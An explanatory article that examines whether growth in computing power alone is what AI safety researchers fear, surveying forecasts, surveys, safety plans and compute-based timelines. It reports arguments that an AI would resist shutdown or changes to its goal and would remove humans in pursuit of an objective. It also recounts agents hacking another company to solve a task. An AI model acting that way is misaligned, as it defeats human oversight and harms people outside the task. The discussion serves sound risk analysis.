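# Is hardware growth alone a central worry of AI safety researchers?

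## What does the "Moore's Law equals doom" scenario claim?

The hardware-only scenario is the claim that growth in computing power alone is enough to bring superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) and catastrophe. It starts from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. On this view, if the doubling continues, computers will surpass the human brain and then take over. The parts of this argument appeared between 1998 and 2008, in forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and in warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, mostly reject the argument in this bare form.

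### What "faster hardware" can mean

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom (1998) recounts this history in a note to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and remarks that Moore's Law has no settled meaning. People use the name for at least four trends, which need not move together.

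Moore wrote about the number of transistors per chip. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has just over 76 billion, and the largest chip in the family Nvidia announced in January 2025 has 92 billion, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia announces the RTX 50-series, led by the $1,999 RTX 5090* (2025). More transistors do not automatically make a chip faster. Designers can use them for memory or additional processing units.

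Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs each second. It affects serial speed, which is how fast a computer can carry out a chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. Adding processors does not speed up such a chain, but it raises total output by letting the computer do many calculations at once, which is called parallel compute. China's LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 ranking, gets its power from parallel compute. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) lists 13,789,440 processor cores, each running at only 1.55 billion cycles a second. That speed is ordinary for a machine of its time, since clock speeds stopped rising steeply in the 2000s.

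Price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and "compute" means the total amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. For graphics processors (GPUs), the parallel chips on which most AI runs, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, and notes that better software often brings large additional speedups. *Chip performance per dollar*, from the research institute Epoch AI, tracks the chips that buyers choose and gives growth of about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. There was almost no growth until mid-2024,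 and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Finally, people can get more computing power by buying more chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Both rates are well above the 1.49-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar. Much of the difference comes from higher spending and, for training, longer runs. That growth depends on budgets and investors' expectations, so Moore's Law does not guarantee that it will continue.

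Bostrom saw early that these trends could diverge. In a postscript of August 2000, he noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors. He therefore proposed reading Moore's Law as a statement about price-performance. He wrote that the relevant quantity for guessing when superintelligence might arrive was how much computing power a sum such as $100 million would buy.

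### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the scenario makes four claims:

1. Computing power doubles at regular intervals.
2. It will therefore pass the computing power of the human brain.
3. A computer with that much power will be intelligent, and further doublings will make it superhuman.
4. The superhuman machines will take control from humans.

Step 1 is about hardware. Step 2 is mostly about hardware too, but it also requires a figure for the brain, which has to come from neuroscience.

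Step 3 needs software, because a computer can be fast enough and still have no program that makes it think. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, calls this a basic objection to forecasting AI from hardware alone. He adds that machine learning weakens the objection, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to code directly. More hardware can therefore help produce the missing software. How much it helps is an empirical question, and the research group AI Impacts spells out a test. If hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware.

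A faster machine can do more, but a doubling curve doesn't show what the machine will try to do or why its aims should conflict with those of humans. To get to a takeover, step 4 therefore needs one premise about the machine's goals and another about its opportunity to act on them.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University on robots that navigate by camera. This work gave him a rough estimate of how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used that estimate to calculate the hardware needed for a humanlike mind, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

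He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer that did the retina's work would need

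100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, some 100,000 times that of the retina. Scaling up in proportion gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Chess provided a check on the brain estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it played, about one thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to such an unnatural task. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction independently.

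To turn the estimate into a date, he had to consider price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of 100 million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a human when humans were plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once the computers to run them cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, suitable machines would appear in the 2020s, and home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

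Moravec gave an argument for step 3, the move from computing power to intelligence. He pointed out that the price of computing fell enormously from 1960 to 1990, yet AI researchers kept working with machines of about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank and their numbers grew, and AI stagnated. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. He concluded that AI improves about as fast as its researchers' hardware does.

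The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's examples came from chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processing power was the limit there. Those researchers chose fields where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason for ability in such fields to follow processor speed. Moravec answered that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if there were a sudden glut of it. He gave a small model that starts with 100 MIPS, requires 100 million for full AI, and assumes that the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or twenty doublings, so full AI arrives in year 20. If half of the researchers were fired and their salaries spent on hardware, it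 would arrive in year 19, but only if the rest could make all the necessary discoveries in time, so the model still depends on progress in software.

Anders Sandberg, another commentator, doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, was a fair sample of the brain. His own rough count of signals between groups of cells in the cortex came to 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith later added that the retina does more than find edges, since it can also anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold increase in the estimate delays the forecast date by only about seven years. A large part of the appeal of such forecasts is that big errors move the date so little, but this is true only while the doubling continues, and only of the date when the hardware arrives.

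In his paper, Moravec compared advancing computers to water rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic already underwater and social interaction still a dry peak. He did not describe a catastrophe, and proposed that people build arks and take to the sea.

### Bostrom's estimate, and the software

Bostrom asked a similar question but gave a range. For the lower end, he used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. For the upper end, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷.

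The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower figure. Bostrom expected the best machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper figure between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether a doubling took 12 or 18 months. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines. He also thought that Moore's Law was of little use for predicting more than about fifteen years ahead.

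On step 3, Bostrom wrote, "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware." He proposed creating the software by imitating how the brain learns, which would require the right learning rules, a suitable initial network and rich sensory input. Cameras and microphones could provide the input. The initial network was harder, since the brain might depend on a vast amount of inborn wiring. He thought this unlikely because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters redirected the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the hearing area of the brain, that area became sensitive to visual features. If a few general principles explain most of how the brain learns, neuroscience might find them fairly soon. His "wild guess" was fifteen years, or about 2012.

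Bostrom expected that once a machine reached the human level, faster hardware would improve it further even if the software stayed the same. Doubling the processor speed would make it think twice as fast, and AIs would also help to build better AIs. But he did not argue that any of this would make the machine hostile. He called it "a contentious topic" whether suitable programming could guarantee that such a machine would never harm humans, and he predicted that people would probably build it with or without the guarantee. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had presented the case for early superintelligence and had not denied that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

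### From hardware to danger: Hawking and de Garis

Hawking made the best-known statement of the alarming conclusion in a 2001 interview with the German magazine *Focus*, but many newspapers garbled it. In the widely circulated AP version, *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), Hawking urged humans to improve themselves by genetic engineering to stay ahead of machines that might "take over the world". The website KurzweilAI.net asked him for his original words. Angelica (2001) explained in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* that the interview had been translated from English into German and back, which shifted the emphasis to genetic engineering.

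In October the *Daily Telegraph* printed the same answer in English in Highfield's (2001) interview, *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*. Hawking said that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but slowly, because one has to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change. Computers, he said, double their speed and memory every 18 months. He warned, "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over." He urgently wanted a direct connection between brain and computer, so that machines would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Hawking did give the warning, then, and the press had mainly misreported his remedy.

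Hawking's argument compares two rates. A doubling every 18 months gives twelve doublings in an 18-year human generation, or about a 4,000-fold gain. He then went straight to machines developing intelligence and taking over. He didn't explain where the software would come from or why the machines would seek control, so his is the closest published statement to the hardware-only scenario. It was only a few sentences long and answered a question about whether robots or genetically engineered humans would succeed mankind.

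Hugo de Garis, who was then directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, presented the other alarming version in 2008. *The Artilect War* extrapolated Moore's Law until a single atom stored one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A handheld object would then hold a trillion trillion bits. If each atom could switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second. He estimated that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each and 10 bits a second per connection. The machine, which he called an artilect (short for "artificial intellect"), would thus be 10²⁴ times as fast as the brain.

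De Garis knew that this ratio compared raw processing power, not intelligence. He noted that the top supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain, yet were "far from being intelligent by human standards". The missing part was knowledge of how brain circuits work, and he counted on molecular-scale engineering to give neuroscientists the tools to find it.

De Garis's paper predicts a catastrophic war among humans over whether to build artilects. He expected people to divide over the question as household robots grew cleverer each year. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, almost as a religion, and "Terrans" would want to prevent it because artilects might come to regard humans as pests and exterminate them. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines existed, and the Cosmists would be ready for them. De Garis estimated that billions would die, by extending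 the rising death tolls of major wars from Napoleon's time to the late 21st century. Hardware matters in this scenario because it makes the choice seem real, but the war would start from human fear and ambition and could break out even if no artilect ever harmed anyone. His evidence that people would divide so evenly and bitterly was that audiences at his talks usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40 on whether to build the machines, which is weak evidence that a world war would follow.

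### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Moravec's price forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) found that a billion FLOP per second cost about $3 that year, where his graph implied about $1. Moravec thought a humanlike machine would need 100 million MIPS, which is about 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second by Grace's conversion. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Review* lists 5.6 × 10¹³ for a 2025 graphics card with a launch price of $999. The conversion is rough, the card's figure is a peak rate, and the price excludes the rest of the computer, but the match is close for a 27-year-old forecast. The card has far too little memory, however, with 16 gigabytes against the 100 million megabytes Moravec thought the machine would need, or about 6,000 times less.

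Bostrom's dates held as well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, within his first window. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which Carlsmith listed in 2020 at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, passed his upper figure within the second window. LineShine stood at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts No. 1* (2026). De Garis extrapolated furthest and made the largest error. Nvidia's 2025 chip has 92 billion transistors, some thirteen orders of magnitude short of a trillion trillion.

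It is unclear whether computers have now overtaken the brain, as step 2 requires, because the computing power needed to match the brain is still uncertain. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. LineShine is far above 10¹⁵ but far below 10²¹.

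When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's hardware estimate in 2005, Bostrom recorded that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and he saw no major one in 2008 either. This is evidence against the simplest reading of step 3, that enough processing power is all general AI requires. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's and Moravec's own forecasts, because Bostrom had allowed extra years for the software and for access to the machines, and Moravec had tied his date to cheap computers. However, both had estimated the power needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go during training, and later forecasters have therefore tried to estimate training compute as well.

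## What have AI safety researchers said about it?

In November 2014 the physicist Lee Smolin wrote that people who warned about AI puzzled him, because "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, replied that this was not the argument made by MIRI, by Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, or in Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*. Other safety researchers rejected the hardware-only scenario before and after him, though several also thought that more computing power makes advanced AI easier to build.

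### Smolin's charge and Muehlhauser's answer

Smolin was commenting on *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier gave for Edge, a website where scientists debate one another. Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had recently called AI a threat to humanity, and Lanier answered that such fears had taken on the character of a religion. Some people expect science to understand the brain soon because knowledge of it is growing exponentially. Lanier objected that even if progress is accelerating, people can't know when they will reach a goal if they don't know how far away it is. The same objection applies to any argument from a doubling curve.

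Muehlhauser was just as doubtful about progress curves. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, he pointed out that some kinds of hardware and software had improved exponentially and others had not. Computer chess had a clear measure of progress, but most branches of AI had none, so nobody could draw a meaningful curve for them. He and his colleagues therefore gave very wide ranges for when human-level AI would arrive, based on many rough considerations instead of one trend.

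Muehlhauser added that he and Bostrom put more weight on later dates for human-level AI than the leading AI scientists did. In a recent survey, the most-cited living AI scientists had given median dates of 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. Muehlhauser did not think human-level AI was likely in the next decade or two, but he wanted safety work to begin at once because he thought it would take several decades. Someone who relied on Moore's Law in the way Smolin described would have named an earlier date, as Moravec had.

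These remarks on timing are now dated. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*). Muehlhauser's reasons for thinking such a system dangerous do not depend on when it arrives.

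Muehlhauser gave two reasons. The first is that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. The second is that control over the world would help a system achieve almost any goal it had. Muehlhauser's example was an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Its best plan would be to turn all available resources into computers for the calculation. It would also try to remove anything that might interrupt the work, including humans, who can build nuclear bombs and rival AIs. For the same reason, it would try to improve itself and stop others from changing its goal. It could do all this without hating humans or wishing to rule them. In this argument, computing hardware is something that an already capable machine would try to acquire.

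Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, bases a similar argument on how engineers build AI. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) describes a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people can't state what they want completely and correctly, so a sufficiently capable machine will do harm in pursuing the objective they gave it. He sees a small case of this in social-media algorithms that learn to get more clicks by manipulating what users prefer. He adds that people couldn't rely on switching the machine off, because it can't reach its objective once it is off and so would take steps to prevent this.

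Several critics rejected the idea that intelligence leads to domination. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that it projects alpha-male psychology onto machines. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that AIs will have no drive for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answered that AIs will develop such drives as a means to whatever objective people give them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand this and still have no reason to stop, if its objective left out what humans cared about. Lanier thought the danger lay in physical devices. He argued that an assassination drone is as deadly in the hands of teenagers as under the control of an algorithm, so society should control the drones. Muehlhauser compared this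 to saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies and not their intelligence.

The dispute is about goals and control, not the speed of the chips. Much depends on whether real AI systems would pursue an objective as single-mindedly as the pi calculator, and there was little evidence on this in 2014 and 2019. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times. The incident supports Russell's claim that a machine may use harmful means to reach a goal that people gave it, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine would try to take over the world.

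### What they expected more hardware to do

Two years before his exchange with Smolin, Muehlhauser had published a list of things he did not assume. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), he and Anna Salamon declined to assume that Moore's Law would continue, that progress in software would follow progress in hardware, or that faster computers would mean faster thought. They still expected computers to be far more powerful in a few decades, even if growth slowed. They wrote that more hardware would not produce machine intelligence by itself, but would help in several ways:

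- Existing methods that rely on brute force would run faster.
- Where no such method existed, plentiful hardware would give researchers a reason to invent one.
- Researchers could run many more experiments on the design of algorithms.
- They could produce and process much larger collections of data.
- The computer industry might grow, and more people would then work on AI.

Only the first of these happens without further discoveries. The pace of the others also depends on how many researchers use the machines and how good their ideas are. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore treated hardware as one of several things that could speed up AI, along with better algorithms, advances in neuroscience and stronger economic incentives.

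Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, was more dismissive. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he called Moore's Law "a red herring". He did not think that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive, or that AI depended on its continuing. He had little interest in how long it would last, so he left that question to people who knew more about chips.

Yudkowsky was also answering a claim that Moore's Law already feeds on itself, since chip engineers use computers to design better chips. He proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or were given computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would change very little, perhaps from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. One reader objected that nobody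 could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Neither of them offered figures from Intel, and Yudkowsky said that he had only partial knowledge. He then modeled researchers who themselves run on ever faster chips, but he found the case unrealistic and not very interesting, because it involves faster minds rather than smarter ones.

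In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote, "Speed alone won't give us AI," as quoted in The Next Web's review of the book, *Human Compatible* (2020). If the algorithm is flawed, a faster computer only gives the wrong answer sooner. In his view, faster machines had mainly helped by shortening experiments, which sped up research. He thought software was holding AI back, and that even a computer as big as the universe would be no use without the right program. He believed the most important missing piece was a way for machines to discover useful abstract actions for themselves. For example, a robot should discover that standing up is worth doing because it makes walking and reaching possible, without a human defining "standing up" and rewarding it. He added that someone might supply this piece at any moment by combining existing ideas.

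Hardware was probably holding AI back more than Russell allowed in 2019. Developers have since trained language models with far more compute, and AI systems now carry out office tasks on their own and have answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades. But developers also used new training methods and much more data, so these successes do not contradict his statement that speed alone is not enough. The 2012 list from Muehlhauser and Salamon holds up better, because it treated large gains from more hardware as possible but not automatic.

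### What surveys have asked

A few prominent people can't speak for a whole field. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked a wider group in August 2020. They wrote to 135 prominent researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The respondents then gave probabilities for five accounts of what had happened, plus "other scenarios":

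- A single AI with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world. The survey called this the "Superintelligence" scenario, after Bostrom's book.
- Developers accidentally trained many AIs to seek influence, and these AIs failed catastrophically once they were capable enough.
- AIs pursued goals that are easy to measure instead of what humans care about, and humans permanently lost some of their influence over the future.
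- Developments in AI made a war between humans worse.
- People deliberately misused AI.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control or erode human influence. Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter gave the "Superintelligence" scenario 5% or less, another quarter gave it 20% or more, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. Their confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, though Clarke and colleagues note that some may just have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first.

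Hardware growth is not the stated cause of the catastrophe in any of the five scenarios, but this is only indirect evidence of what the respondents thought about hardware. In the first scenario, an AI becomes capable "quickly" for unstated reasons, which could include a sudden supply of computing power. "Other scenarios" might include the hardware-only scenario. However, some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of their scenarios had never appeared in public. Those could not have been the hardware-only scenario, because Hawking's warning about it had been in newspapers since 2001.

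The survey also defined an AI catastrophe so broadly that it included disasters that better use of AI would have prevented, and it did not make this clear to respondents. Its write-up acknowledges this weakness and advises readers to treat the results with caution.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a safety researcher. Clarke and colleagues chose their sample mostly by employer, whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required its 272 participants to have at least either two years of work on AI risk or three substantive publications. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing how others answered. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced systems, while 102 worked at universities. The study is therefore a better guide to academic opinion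 than to the views of safety staff at those companies.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* summarises what appears to be the same study. The experts estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next five years unless developers and governments add safeguards. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The greatest risks they named were AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as deception or self-replication, and people using AI to develop weapons. They also ranked the race between AI developers among the top five threats. Of these risks, the race is the most closely related to hardware because it gives companies a reason to buy more chips, but the experts were concerned that competing companies put speed before safety.

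The largest surveys cover AI researchers in general. Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, using nearly the same questions each time. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The forecast has moved nineteen years closer since the first round:

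| Survey round | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

These dates depend heavily on the wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that when the latest AI Impacts survey asked about machines taking over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than under the other wording. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

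Respondents also estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the latest round, the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 round, participants rated how much concern eleven more specific scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. According to AI Impacts, at least a third thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half thought so about the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality. All three are about how people might use AI or who would gain from it.

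AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses, and only about 10% of recipients answered. According to Portfolio, the authors think researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew names from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, and AI had changed a great deal by then.

AI Impacts does ask respondents to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if the cost of computing had fallen less. But this question is about what makes AI more capable. A respondent could credit cheap computing with nearly all recent progress and still think that the danger comes from badly chosen goals, or that there is no danger.

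In an older survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. The options included "faster computing hardware." Respondents could choose more than one, and more of them chose cognitive science than hardware. This was before language models became the leading approach, so today's researchers might answer quite differently.

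None of these surveys asked whether growth in computing power alone would be enough to bring superhuman AI and catastrophe, so there is no figure for how many safety researchers accept or reject the hardware-only scenario. The best evidence that they reject it is direct statements like Muehlhauser's and Russell's. In the surveys, researchers choosing among specific dangers spread their concern over misdirected AI systems, misuse, war and the concentration of power.

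### Compute in current safety documents

Safety plans have to deal with compute in more detail because they must specify when safeguards need to be ready. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers set out how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. They distinguish four sources of harm, and hardware growth is not among them: people misusing a system, a system knowingly acting against its developers' intentions, a system making mistakes, and interactions among many people and systems.

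The plan assumes that developers will keep building AI much as they do now, by training systems on data with large amounts of compute. It also assumes that ability will grow without large jumps as inputs such as compute and research effort gradually increase. If this is right, a company can test its safeguards on each system and improve them before it builds a much more capable one. Hardware growth is then a rough measure of how much warning the company will have. If a small increase in compute produced a very large gain in ability, the company could have a dangerous system and safeguards tested only on weaker ones.

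The assumption relates progress to inputs, not to calendar time. The authors allow that AI systems might take over much of AI research, which could make progress much faster. Ability might still rise smoothly with research effort, but developers could go through several generations of systems in the time one takes now. Buying chips more slowly would not necessarily prevent this, since part of the acceleration would come from better research.

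The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of existing research by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its individual writers or the governments that supported it. It covers malicious use, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider social effects such as job losses. Like the Google DeepMind plan, it discusses compute as part of the explanation of how AI becomes more capable. AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres because they expect computing power to remain important.

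The report treats continued growth as uncertain. By 2030, progress could plausibly slow because developers run short of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply because AI speeds up AI research. An energy shortage would limit how much hardware companies can run, which could delay the more advanced dangers, including loss of control. It would do much less to limit fraud and fake images, which existing models and chips already make possible.

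## Do safety researchers forecast AI from computing power?

Some of the most influential forecasts in AI safety start from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a world-changing AI system and when a developer could afford it. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the foundation probably held most of the money in AI safety, so its expectations mattered to the whole field. Cotra's report is the best evidence that safety researchers pay attention to hardware trends. It uses those trends to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and even that estimate depends on several other assumptions.

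### From running a brain to training one

Open Philanthropy had earlier been sceptical of such forecasts. In a 2015 review for the foundation, revised in 2016, Muehlhauser was inclined to give "very little weight" to the brain-based method that Moravec and Bostrom had used in 1998. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude. Good algorithms could also make up for scarce hardware, and vice versa, so no single amount of computing power corresponded to a given ability. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably had as much computing power as a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that fed itself and built a home with others.

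Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced a forecast based on the compute needed to train a mind instead of the computing power needed to run one. Training starts with a neural network whose settings are random and adjusts them slightly after each of a huge number of attempts at a task. Training produces the software, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess separately when someone will write it, but she does have to assume that training can produce the required ability at all. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be good enough, given a large but not astronomical amount of compute.

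She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she took her estimates of the compute from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest anchor is the learning that one person does while growing up. At Carlsmith's figure for the brain, thirty years of it comes to about

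10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, because she expected machines to learn much less efficiently than people. The highest anchor, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, counts the calculations of every animal nervous system throughout evolution. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The anchors therefore ranged from about 100,000 times GPT-3's training compute to more than 10¹⁷ times.

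Most of the forecast rests on anchors between these extremes. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explains how they work in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). These anchors assume a network ten times the size of the human brain, in case brains are better designed than artificial networks. The computing power needed for training then depends on how long each attempt at the task takes. A person can tell a cat from a dog in a second, but may need months to write a scientific paper. For the same network and number of attempts, attempts that last a day need 86,400 times as much computing power as attempts that last a second.

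Technical reviewers disputed this part of the report more than any other, because many long tasks can be divided into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without training on whole essays. If scientific research can be divided in the same way, training needs far less compute than the long-task anchors suggest.

Karnofsky also addressed the comparison with honeybees. By Cotra's measure, large AI models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was a bit smaller than a mouse's. An intern at Open Philanthropy compared the AI of the time with honeybees and concluded that AI could probably match the most impressive things bees do. This gives some support to comparing models with brains by size, but it is one informal comparison, and a honeybee's brain is far smaller than a human's.

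### From a compute requirement to a date

To convert an amount of compute into a forecast year, Cotra projected how much compute a dollar would buy, how much developers would spend, and how much better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for the same result. Forecasters often combine physical compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, "effective compute".

A simplified calculation shows how the projections fit together. Karnofsky put the 2021 cost of training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting days to months at about a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world. Cotra expected that a growing economy would eventually let developers spend a trillion dollars or more on training. The cost would thus have to fall by a factor of a million. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, which gives about 1.32 times as much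 computing per dollar each year. She also assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Effective compute per dollar then grows about 1.7-fold a year:

1.7²⁶ ≈ 1,000,000.

The cost reaches a trillion dollars after about 26 years, in 2047. Better chips and better algorithms contribute about equally to the fall.

Cotra repeated the exercise for each anchor. According to Epoch AI, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Combining these gave her a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

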